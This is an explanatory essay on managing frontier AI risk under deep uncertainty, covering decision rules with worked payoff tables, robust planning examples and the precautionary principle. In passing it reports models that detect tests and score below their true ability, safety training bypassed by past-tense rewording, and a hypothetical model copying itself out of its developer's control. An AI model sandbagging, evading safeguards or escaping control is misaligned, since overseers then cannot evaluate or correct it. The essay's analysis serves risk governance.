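# Managing the risks of AI development when outcomes are uncertain

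## Why is risk from advanced AI hard to manage?

Risk management means identifying what could go wrong, judging how likely and how bad it would be, and reducing the risk to a level that someone has decided to accept. Airlines, chemical plants and hospitals have done this for decades, and developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) now try to do the same. At the severe end, they worry that a system could help someone build a biological weapon or mount a serious cyberattack, or that it could escape human control entirely. Nobody yet knows how likely such a disaster is, but developers still have to decide whether to train a system, whether to use it in-house and whether to release it.

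### The basic terms and the standard cycle

A hazard is something that could cause harm, however unlikely. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A safeguard is any measure that reduces either one, and residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Engineers often calculate risk by multiplying likelihood by severity. By that measure, a hazard with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of killing ten people carries the same risk as one with a one-in-100,000 chance each year of killing 1,000, since both come to an expected 0.01 deaths a year. Many people would still dread the larger disaster more, and we can't tell from this calculation whether they are right to.

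*Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, is a common template for managing risk. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote it for organisations of any size or sector. It is only guidance, so a company can follow it but cannot be certified for doing so. ISO confirmed the text in 2023 and now lists it as due for revision.

Suppose a town wants to open a public swimming pool. Under ISO 31000, it starts by defining the scope and criteria. The scope covers what the pool is for, who will come and, if the town is careful, foreseeable misuse, such as teenagers climbing in at night. The criteria set how much risk the town will accept, and the town should decide on them before it sees any results. The staff then identify hazards, such as deep water, and the events they make possible, such as a small child falling in unseen. In the analysis, they estimate how likely each event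 is and how bad it would be, using years of drowning records from other pools. In the evaluation, they compare those estimates with the criteria. If the risk is too high, the town reduces it and repeats the analysis to judge the residual risk. The town keeps monitoring the pool after it opens, and if someone nearly drowns in the first summer, it starts the process again.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety standards rank ways of reducing a risk by how reliable they are likely to be. For example, among ways to prevent drowning in a swimming pool, making the pool shallower ranks highest because the protection is part of the design. A fence with a self-closing gate ranks lower because someone can prop the gate open, and a warning sign ranks last because swimmers may ignore it.

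### Known odds, unknown odds and deep uncertainty

The cycle works well when the odds are known, as they are in a casino. A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, and a winning bet of 1 on a single number pays 35. The gambler's expected result is (1/37 × 35) − (36/37 × 1) = −1/37, a loss of about 2.7% of the stake. The casino can't predict where the ball will land next, but its income over a million spins is nearly fixed.

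In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used the word "risk" only for cases where someone knows how the outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases. That knowledge can come from calculation, as with a die, or from records. In one of Knight's examples, champagne bottles burst in the cellar, but the producer loses a nearly constant share of them and adds the loss to the price. Fire insurers do much the same with buildings. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where no such group exists, because the situation is "in a high degree unique". His distinction has lasted, although safety engineers use "risk" more broadly and speak of the risk from a new technology whether or not anyone knows the odds.

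Knight accepted that for a single decision taken on its own, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable, since people have to act on a guess anyway. Someone who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls has to bet as though the chances were even, while someone who knows that there are three reds to every black puts the chance of red at 75%. But the distinction matters in practice because sensible people hardly ever take a decision in isolation. They treat it as one of many in a lifetime, so that good and bad luck partly cancel. Knight allowed one exception, a decision in which a person's whole fortune or life is at stake. A catastrophe on the scale of a society would be a similar case, because there would be no later bets to make up the loss.

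RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* says that deep uncertainty exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the possible outcomes. Any one of the three is enough. The idea goes back to *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study of very long-term policy-making. RAND's researchers object to "predict-then-act", the habit of settling on a forecast and then choosing whatever suits it best. They argue that when the forecast is weak, this habit leads to overconfidence and to policies that are vulnerable to surprises. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without agreed probabilities.

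Some AI risks are more uncertain than others. Fraud with AI-generated media already happens, so researchers can study it. For harms that may come from future abilities, the evidence consists of laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Even when a misuse is easy to foresee, its probability can be hard to estimate. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) point out in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* that anyone can predict that somebody will trick a code-writing system into producing malware, but it is unclear how to put a probability on this before the system is in wide use.

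### Where frontier AI strains the cycle

Risk from advanced AI is hard to manage partly because a frontier model has no fixed intended use. Banks, hospitals and schools build on the same model, and some customers train it further on their own data, so it is hard to say who is the producer and who is the user. Zanotti and colleagues compare this with an earthquake. Nobody can prevent an earthquake, but surveyors can count the people and buildings in the danger zone and check which buildings would stand. By contrast, nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model, so nobody can list the people a failure would reach or say how badly it would hurt them. Developers could still do more to identify potential uses. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically write down how people might misuse their systems.

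Identifying hazards is harder still, because models develop abilities that nobody designed. Engineers train a model towards a mathematical target, such as predicting the next word of a text, but this target captures only part of what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, concludes that developers cannot always predict what behaviour will emerge from training. Developers test finished models, but laboratory results are a poor guide to behaviour in use, a problem the report calls the "evaluation gap". Testers may give a model less computing time or worse tools than its later users will have. Some models can tell a test from real use, and in experiments some have scored below their true ability. Researchers have also got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past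 tense.

The town could look up past drownings for its analysis, but frontier AI has no comparable record. Most entries in public databases of AI incidents come from voluntary reports, which Ziosi and colleagues warn may over-represent incidents that caught the public's attention. No database can include a kind of accident that has not happened yet. Residual risk also depends on how often safeguards fail, and the safeguards are just as new. In one public competition, entrants collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. This is good evidence that the safeguards can be bypassed, but it does not show how often a successful attack would lead to serious harm.

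AI developers depart most visibly from established risk management in how they evaluate risk. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. Ziosi and colleagues object that ability is only a proxy for risk. A model's skill at finding software flaws is more dangerous when criminals have access to it and their targets are badly defended, and a threshold based only on the model accounts for neither factor. The objection is sound, but the developers' choice is understandable because they can test for an ability now, while a credible estimate of risk per year of use would require an accident record that does not exist.

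Risk from advanced AI is also hard to manage because the baseline for measuring it can change. Many developers assess marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what would exist without it, rather than absolute risk, the total risk it poses. European transport regulators make a similar comparison when they require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. AI developers, however, choose different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' current models. If each company compares its model with its rivals' latest releases, each increase in risk can look small while the total grows.

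Rapid progress makes the risks of AI harder to manage. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best AI agents of late 2025 could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. By December 2026, the strongest models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Major legislation usually takes years, so it has trouble keeping up. A developer's own monitoring can also fall behind, since the users, their tools and the model itself may all have changed since the last assessment.

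Monitoring manages risk by learning from accidents, so it is of little use against an accident that nobody can recover from. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot take them back, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards and run the model without monitoring. The extreme case would be loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it.

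Finally, experts disagree about more than probabilities. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. They left open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. These are disagreements about how the world works, and more careful probability estimates will not resolve them. People also disagree about values, such as how to weigh a small chance of mass death against faster medical research. Frontier AI therefore meets all three parts of RAND's definition, although meeting any one would be enough.

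Some of the difficulty comes from how people manage AI risk rather than from the technology itself. Ziosi and colleagues sort their open problems into three classes: the science is unsettled, AI does not fit established risk management, or people broadly agree on what to do but do it badly or not at all. About a third of the problems they list belong to the last class, including patchy documentation and assessors who depend on the company they assess for money and access. Neither of these results from deep uncertainty, and developers and regulators could start on both without a breakthrough in forecasting.

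### The evidence dilemma

Timing also makes the risk hard to manage. AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects comes in slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that turn out to be useless or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". They have governments in mind, but a developer with a finished model and inconclusive tests is in much the same position.

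Acting early on AI risks can produce rules that soon become less effective, while waiting for stronger evidence can allow serious harm. Some early rules for AI apply once the computing power used in training passes a set amount. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which may make such thresholds less effective. In 2025, several companies chose not to wait for proof of danger. They released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If the models posed no such danger, the safeguards needlessly blocked some requests from legitimate researchers, but without them the first proof of danger might have been an attack.

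Much therefore depends on which mistakes people can undo. A company can quickly loosen an unnecessary safeguard. A badly drafted law takes longer to repeal, particularly once businesses have organised themselves around it, and model weights cannot be recalled once published. The choice is hardest when restricting too much and restricting too little would both be difficult to reverse, as when a government considers banning a whole class of open releases.

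Waiting does not reliably produce evidence about AI risks. Developers keep much of what they know about their training data and internal tests private, often for commercial reasons, and competition gives them reason to move on to the next model before anyone has studied the last one. Someone therefore has to collect the evidence deliberately, and China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures for this, including safety evaluations, disclosure rules, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. These measures impose some burden, but they are among the easier ones to justify early because they yield information even if the feared harm never occurs.

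## How can one decide when the probabilities are unknown?

Decision theorists' rules for choosing under deep uncertainty can lead to different choices, so it helps to apply them all to one decision. Suppose a developer has trained a new model and can release it fully, release it in stages, or wait. In a staged release, the developer would start with a small group of users and write down in advance the conditions under which it would stop. The model may turn out to be safe, manageable (it causes harm that society can deal with) or dangerous. The table shows what each choice would be worth to society in each case, in made-up units.

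| | Safe | Manageable | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 60 | −1,000 |
| Proceed in stages | 80 | 50 | −60 |
| Wait | 20 | 30 | −10 |

A full release is the best choice if the model is safe or manageable, but by far the worst if the model is dangerous.

### Four rules for the same choice

To use expected value, the developer multiplies each payoff by its probability, adds up the results for each option and takes the option with the highest total. Doss-Gollin (2026), in *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, writes this as choosing the action a that maximises Σ U(a, s) p(s), where U(a, s) is the payoff of action a in state s and p(s) is the probability of that state. The rule needs a probability for every state, which the developer lacks.

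The developer can still ask how high the chance of danger would have to be to change the decision. Call that chance p, and assume that the two better states are equally likely, so that each has a probability of (1 − p)/2. The expected values are then:

- proceed: (100 + 60)(1 − p)/2 − 1,000p = 80 − 1,080p
- proceed in stages: (80 + 50)(1 − p)/2 − 60p = 65 − 125p
- wait: (20 + 30)(1 − p)/2 − 10p = 25 − 35p

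Proceeding and staging are equally good when 80 − 1,080p = 65 − 125p, which gives p = 15/955, or about 1.6%. Staging and waiting are equally good when 65 − 125p = 25 − 35p, which gives p = 40/90, or about 44%. The developer should proceed if the chance of danger is below 1.6%, use stages if it is between 1.6% and 44%, and wait if it is higher. A rough estimate is often enough to choose, but two experts who put the chance of danger at 1% and 3% would disagree about a full release, and there may be no evidence to show which is right.

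The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule, called maximin, that needs no probabilities. The developer chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes here are −1,000 for proceeding, −60 for staging and −10 for waiting, so the developer waits.

Leonard Savage, another statistician, suggested comparing regrets instead. Regret is the gap between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same state. If the model proves safe, for example, the best payoff is 100, so a developer that waited and got 20 has a regret of 80.

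| | Safe | Manageable | Dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 0 | 990 | 990 |
| Proceed in stages | 20 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Wait | 80 | 30 | 0 | 80 |

Under minimax regret, the developer chooses staging because its largest possible regret is smaller than that of any other option. Maximin and minimax regret are both cautious, but only minimax regret counts a missed benefit as a loss.

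Robust satisficing means looking for an option that is good enough in as many plausible futures as possible. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines the version that Lempert and colleagues use, in which a robust strategy is one "with small regret over a wide range of plausible futures". Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on what counts as small, so decision-makers presumably have to set the limit themselves.

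In the table, which options are good enough depends heavily on the limit. If the developer accepts a regret of up to 50, only staging passes in all three states. If it accepts 80, waiting passes as well. If it accepts only 25, no option passes in every state, and proceeding and staging each pass in two. Counting the states then ranks these two equally, although proceeding fails with a loss of 1,000 and staging with a loss of 60.

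### How the verdict depends on the numbers

The payoffs are invented, so these verdicts are not evidence about any real model. Changing the numbers one at a time is more useful, because it shows which assumptions a real decision would depend on.

| Change | Expected value | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Proceed below 1.6%, stages up to 44%, then wait | Wait | Stages |
| Staging a dangerous model costs 500, not 60 | Proceed below 2.9%, stages up to 7.5%, then wait | Wait | Wait |
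| Waiting costs 200 in the dangerous case, not 10 | Proceed below 1.6%, stages above that | Stages | Stages |
| Fully releasing a dangerous model costs 10,000, not 1,000 | Proceed below 0.15%, stages up to 44%, then wait | Wait | Stages |

Staging a dangerous model could cost 500 if the stopping conditions worked badly, for instance because staff missed the warning signs. Minimax regret is quite sensitive to this cost. It switches from staging to waiting as soon as the cost passes 90, because the regret from staging is then more than 80.

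Waiting could lead to a loss of 200 if a competitor released a similar model anyway and the developer had learned nothing that would help limit the damage. Staging is then the better choice even under maximin. The rule leads to waiting only when waiting has the least bad worst case, and anyone who uses it to argue for waiting has to defend that factual claim.

The assumption that the two better states are equally likely matters less. If "safe" takes all the remaining probability, the switch from proceeding to staging comes at a 2.1% chance of danger, and if "manageable" takes it all, the switch comes at 1.1%. The switch from staging to waiting comes between 29% and 55%. Staging therefore has the highest expected value for any chance of danger from 3% to 28%, however the rest is divided. A developer can use expected value without everyone agreeing on one probability, as long as all their estimates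 fall within that range. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a similar approach, a version of robust satisficing in which a plan must have an acceptable expected result under every set of probabilities that fits the evidence.

### Objections to the rules

Maximin compares options only by their worst cases. If releasing a safe model were worth a million instead of 100, the developer would still have to wait. It would also have to wait if staging a dangerous model meant a loss of only 11, giving up 60 in the safe case to avoid losing 1 more in the dangerous one. Defenders can answer that the rule suits only decisions where the worst outcome is intolerable and gains above a secure minimum matter little. That is a reasonable case against the full release, with its loss of 1,000, but it does not help much in choosing between worst cases of −60 and −10. The developer could use maximin to rule out options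 it cannot tolerate, then choose among the rest by another rule.

A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option the developer would not choose can change the choice between two others. Suppose a fourth option is to spend the money on public defences against dangerous AI, and that this is worth −40 if the model is safe, −20 if it is manageable and 40 if it is dangerous. Its largest regret is 140, so the developer would not choose it. But it raises the best possible result in the dangerous case from −10 to 40. This increases the largest regret from staging from 50 to 100, while the largest regret from waiting stays at 80, so the developer should now wait instead of staging.

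One reply is that regret measures what someone gave up, so a new option ought to make a difference. This is fair if the option is realistic. But the rule can still be manipulated, so a developer using it should fix the list of options before calculating anything and check whether removing one changes the result.

A defence of robust satisficing has to explain why anyone should settle for an option that is merely good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss an older rule by the researcher Martin Starr, in which the chooser considers every possible way of assigning probabilities and takes the option that comes out best under the largest share of them. On the original table, staging comes out best under about 64% of the possible assignments, waiting under 32% and proceeding under 3%. Starr's rule is robust, yet the chooser still looks for the best option. The case for "good enough" is mostly practical,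 because people who would never agree on a full ranking of outcomes can sometimes agree on a minimum, such as the lowest water level that a city can live with.

Expected value has a different weakness, because tiny probabilities of vast harm can outweigh everything else. If fully releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of L, the developer should stop preferring full release to staging once the chance of danger reaches 15/(L − 45). This threshold is the 1.6% above for a loss of 1,000, about one in 67,000 for a loss of a million, and about one in 67 million for a loss of a billion. Anyone who can describe a bad enough disaster could therefore block a project without showing that the disaster is at all likely. Philosophers call this problem "fanaticism".

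The developer could ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but the result then depends on how it divides up the risk. A one-in-a-million chance of disaster each day looks negligible, yet it comes to about one in 2,700 over a year. The developer could also limit how bad it counts any outcome as being, but it would then treat a disaster at the limit and one ten times larger as equally bad.

Two other replies seem stronger to me than either of these would suggest on its own, because they do not require changing the rule.

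Tiny chances of vast harm do not automatically favour caution, because delaying a system can also lead to vast harm, for example if it would have helped to stop a pandemic. An estimate of one in 67 million is also hard to trust, because the chance of a mistake in the estimate is far larger. Not every argument about AI disasters depends on multiplying a minute probability by an enormous loss. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 5% can oppose the full release on the original payoffs.

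### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, starts from a plan instead of a forecast. The people with a stake in the decision agree on their goals, the plans worth testing and the main unknowns, and analysts build a computer model that connects them. The analysts run each plan through hundreds or thousands of plausible futures and record where it meets the goals. Then they search the results for the conditions that best separate success from failure. They can then change the plan and test it again, looking especially for new futures in which the revised version fails. The finished plan includes signposts, which are things to monitor, and triggers, which are the readings at which a prepared change takes effect.

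The staged release is a small example. Suppose that the stopping conditions sometimes fail, and that a dangerous model then causes the full loss of 1,000 instead of 60. If the chance of danger is 10%, staging has a higher expected value than waiting unless the conditions fail more than about 33% of the time. If the chance of danger is 20%, that limit drops to about 12%. People who disagree about the danger can therefore see that the plan depends on whether the developer would really stop. A signpost could be drills in which testers plant a warning sign without telling the staff. Missing more than one drill in ten could be the trigger for pausing the rollout.

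The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the large dams on the Colorado River, has used these methods on a much bigger scale. The river supplies more than 40 million people, and a bad forecast has already undermined planning for its use. According to the bureau's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations* (2026), the states divided the water assuming an average flow of about 18 million acre-feet a year. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) From 2000 to 2024, the flow averaged only 12.9 million acre-feet a year.

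The Bureau of Reclamation needed new rules for the Colorado River's two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, after 2026. Its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains why the agency moved away from the usual method of simulating many possible futures and reporting the percentage in which something goes wrong. That percentage depends heavily on which futures the analysts include, and scientists do not agree on how likely the different river flows are. Planners overlook plausible harm if the analysts are too optimistic, and people pay for protection or go without water unnecessarily if the analysts are too pessimistic.

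The agency instead simulated each plan from 2027 to 2060 in 1,200 futures, which combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs. It scored each plan by the share of futures in which the plan met a goal. One goal was to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month, because the dam cannot generate power if the lake falls below 3,490 feet. The agency ranked the plans by these scores but did not present the scores as chances of success.

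It then looked for the conditions under which each plan failed. The Supply Driven plan was likely to let Lake Powell fall below 3,500 feet if the flow averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over a ten-year drought. From 2012 to 2021, the flow averaged 11.8 million. A repeat of the recent past would probably make the plan fail, so people can see the problem without accepting a particular climate forecast.

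In August 2026, the Interior Department (2026), which oversees the agency, adopted a ten-year framework that sets outer limits, such as releasing between 5 and 12 million acre-feet a year from Lake Powell. The government expects to issue new operating rules within those limits about every two years. The analysis could show where each plan would fail, but not who should give up water, and the states had not agreed on how to share the shortage. Von Kaenel reported in *Feds impose Colorado River cuts as reservoirs hit record lows* (2026) that the government ended the deadlock by placing the immediate burden on the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada), which could lead to a legal fight between states.

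A weakness of robust decision making is that its results depend on which futures the analysts choose. Suppose one plan works in every wet future and no dry one, while another works in 70% of each kind. In a set of 80 wet futures and 20 dry ones, the first plan scores 80% and the second 70%. In a set with 50 of each, the first scores 50% and the second still scores 70%. Mogensen and Thorstad raise a closely related worry, that robust satisficing may rely on hidden probabilities. Counting futures gives each the same weight, which is much like calling them equally likely.

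Practitioners accept part of this objection. *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it justified but replies that there are methods for finding relevant scenarios and that very unrealistic worst cases are a distraction. Reclamation designed its set of futures to cover a wide range with few gaps. Its finding about the 11.9 million acre-feet also depends less on the choice of futures than the percentages do, because adding more dry futures would change a plan's score much more than it would change the flow at which the plan fails. None of this helps with futures that nobody thought to include.

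### Planning the order of decisions

Adaptive pathways are a related method with more emphasis on timing. Planners identify the conditions under which the present measures will no longer be good enough, without having to predict the year. They list the measures that could replace them and estimate how long each would take to put in place. They then choose a signpost that will give enough warning, take the steps that are useful now and avoid steps that would close off later options.

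London's flood defences show how this works. The Thames Barrier closes to keep high tides out of the city, and it will have to close more often as the sea rises. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* warns that closing it too often would leave too little time for maintenance and make it less reliable. *APSP Fact sheet 4 Options Thresholds* (2021) therefore includes a threshold of 50 closures a year on average. Higher river walls upstream would let the agency leave the barrier open for more tides, but builders have to finish them before closures reach that threshold.

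The Environment Agency reviews the evidence for its Thames Estuary 2100 plan every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to *Taking an adaptive approach*. These reviews have already changed the timetable. *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the deadline for upgrading the upstream defences has moved from 2065 to 2050. The deadline for deciding how to replace or improve the Thames Barrier has moved from 2050 to 2040, so that the chosen option can be operating by 2070. All the options for the barrier remain open in the meantime.

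The Thames plan allows thirty years between the decision and the finished work. An AI developer may have only months between one model and the next, so it would need to hold reviews much more often and have safeguards ready before the trigger is reached.

### Using these methods for AI

Work on applying these methods to AI has so far produced arguments and proposals, but nothing comparable to the Colorado study. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, describes software that would generate tens of thousands of scenarios, with events such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that halts chip exports. Policy institutes could use the software to find where their plans fail. The author did not know of anyone doing this for AI governance.

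A major obstacle is the lack of a trustworthy model. Water that enters a reservoir has to flow out, evaporate or stay there, so Reclamation can calculate how a release rule affects the lake's level. Nobody can similarly calculate how an AI release policy affects the number of cyberattacks. Analysts could vary their assumptions about cause and effect as well as the numbers, but much of what they learned would then be about the assumptions. This can still be worth doing. The small test of the staged release used made-up payoffs, but it still showed that the developer should check how reliable the stopping conditions are.

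Other researchers have adopted the general approach without the simulations. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that regulators should have the means to act early and should adjust quickly as conditions change. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that public bodies should not rely on one forecast of progress up to 2030.

The capability thresholds in AI developers' published safety policies already work as triggers, but Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that each threshold applies within a single company and covers only one type of hazard. A model might, for example, copy itself out of its developer's control but fail to make itself more capable. Mengesha finds no explicit trigger or agreed response for such a case in current policies, so the people involved might first discuss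 it during a crisis.

Mengesha suggests a public register of scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The responsible authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their trigger occurred. Parties that disagree about the probability of an event could still say what they would do if it happened. But Mengesha expects resistance, because a written trigger reduces a company's freedom to respond to competition, and false alarms would create pressure to relax the standards.

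Signposts for AI may also be hard to see. Reclamation can measure the level of Lake Powell, but a new model's developer holds much of the evidence about it, and governments may classify what they know. The LessWrong proposal warns that outsiders may then see a signpost only when it is already time to react. They would have to prepare for many scenarios, most of which would never happen, and that is expensive.

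## What does the precautionary principle ask for, and what would delay cost?

Environmental policymakers have had to act on uncertain threats for decades, and many rely on the precautionary principle. The principle has several versions, all of which hold that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. German environmental policy had a forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the mid-1970s, and the European Union later wrote the principle into its treaty. The versions differ so much that people can support one and reject another.

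### From Rio to Wingspread

Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle in 1992, as Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under it, governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to put off "cost-effective" protection. The principle does not specify how much protection is enough. A developer that followed it could not skip testing a model for biological-weapons ability merely because nobody had proved that the model would help an attacker. The developer could still release the model if the tests found little such ability, or if the cost of further safeguards would far exceed their likely benefit.

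A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists wrote a stronger version, the *Wingspread Statement*, in 1998. Under it, people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The threat does not have to be serious or irreversible, and the precautions do not have to be cost-effective. Whoever proposes the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". For AI, a developer would have to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

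In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), the philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes the weak form of the principle, in which uncertainty is not a reason against taking precautions, from the strong form, in which it is a reason for taking them. Campaigners often mix the two. The Sierra Club's *We support the precautionary principle* (2001), for example, combines the Wingspread burden of proof with the Rio wording in one paragraph and leaves out the word "cost-effective".

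### Does the strong form rule out everything?

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argued that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Precautions carry risks of their own, so anyone who applies the principle to every risk has to reject regulation, inaction and everything in between.

Suppose a city is deciding whether to allow driverless cars. If it allows them, some will crash and kill people. But if they crash less often than human drivers, banning them will cause deaths too. Both choices raise "threats of harm to human health", and nobody can prove that either is harmless.

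A defender of the strong form can reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants change, so the city should keep human drivers until someone shows that the new cars are safe. That gives an answer, but it depends on having a reason to trust the status quo. For driverless cars the reason is weak, since human drivers kill many people. The reason is stronger for AI systems that might escape human control. People have survived a long time without such systems, which is decent evidence that they could survive another ten years without them.

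Sunstein also explains why the principle seems to give guidance when it does not. People feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and they tend to think of nature as benign. They worry about dangers that come easily to mind, neglect how unlikely a bad outcome is, and overlook the side effects of regulation. Some of these habits probably inflate fears about AI. Others may reduce them, because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe that people could remember. Knowing about these habits does not settle whether a particular precaution is worth taking.

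The objection is much weaker against the Rio version. Sunstein accepts that a low probability of disaster can justify regulation, and compares the sensible part of the principle to buying insurance. He also cites a collection of cases where governments reacted too slowly to real dangers such as asbestos.

### Narrower versions, and how they fit AI

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend the precautionary principle in 2006 by limiting when it applies. He drew on John Rawls, who thought that maximin, the worst-case rule, makes sense only under three conditions. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option secures, and the other options must have outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner added that these outcomes must be realistic.

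Loss of control meets the condition about probabilities fairly easily. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, in which the median estimate of the existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. The researchers had no accident record to use, so their estimates are hard to rely on. The estimates do help show that the danger is realistic, as Gardiner requires, because many specialists put it at several per cent, although they could share a mistake.

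Extinction is plainly an unacceptable outcome, but waiting secures a minimum only if no competitor goes ahead with the same system.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Someone with a comfortable income may care little about becoming richer, but someone with cancer cares a great deal about a cure. The condition might hold for a model that would make office work slightly faster and fail for one that could transform medicine. Gardiner's principle therefore supports holding back a particular release more readily than banning advanced AI.

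*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's approach. It argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation fit people's intuitions better than any single principle, and that nobody can rank those practices from weak to strong. This seems to describe correctly how careful people behave, but a regulator would still need a way to decide which practice suits which case.

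In the 2015 book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel, another philosopher, kept the principle general but limited what it can justify by requiring precautions to be proportional to the threat. Proportionality requires consistency, which means that a version of the principle that supports a measure must not also count against it. It also requires efficiency, which means choosing the measure with the lowest costs and side effects from among those that pass the consistency test.

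Whether a pause in AI development is consistent with the precautionary principle depends on how much evidence a threat needs before it counts. If a plausible mechanism is enough, loss of control counts, but so do the dangers of pausing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Work could move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps ahead when it ends. Enforcement could require a control apparatus that pushes politics toward totalitarianism. Someone who wants a worldwide ban has to show either that it would avoid these threats or that the evidence for them falls short of a standard that loss of control meets. This is far easier to show for a rule that developers must test models before release.

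The efficiency test also favours targeted measures. If a staged release would lower the risk as much as a year's halt, the developer should choose the staged release. The test does not rule out a halt if nothing else would work.

Neither repair specifies how much we may give up for a precaution, and Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023) report in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* that vagueness is one of the most common complaints about the principle. Buchak would replace the principle with a formula that gives bad outcomes extra weight but still counts good ones. Suppose a student has a 10% chance of success as a musician, worth 10, and a 99% chance of success as a lawyer, worth 1. Failure is worth nothing. Music has the slightly higher expected value, at 1 compared with 0.99 for law. A cautious student could square the chance of success, which gives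 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 for music and about 0.98 for law, and so choose law.

Buchak thinks individuals may reasonably choose their own attitude to risk, but that when they decide for others whose attitudes they do not know, they should assume the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have. Buchak applies this rule to future people who will live with climate change. It carries over fairly naturally to AI, where a few companies take risks on behalf of people they have never asked. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) likewise argues that risk aversion is a better basis for the precautionary principle than aversion to unknown probabilities.

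### Calls for a pause

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared protocols to ensure that systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt. That standard puts the burden of proof on developers, much as the Wingspread Statement does.

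Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but the leading developers carried on training larger models. The lack of a catastrophe since then is weak evidence that the warning was wrong, because the letter was largely about where the race was heading. Some people may still take it as a sign that the warning was wrong, and the episode fits two of the dangers on Bostrom's list: pausing too early can make people less willing to pause later, and an unheeded warning can discredit those who gave it.

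Later campaigners proposed conditions instead of a fixed period. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Bostrom, they want nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, under a treaty with no end date.

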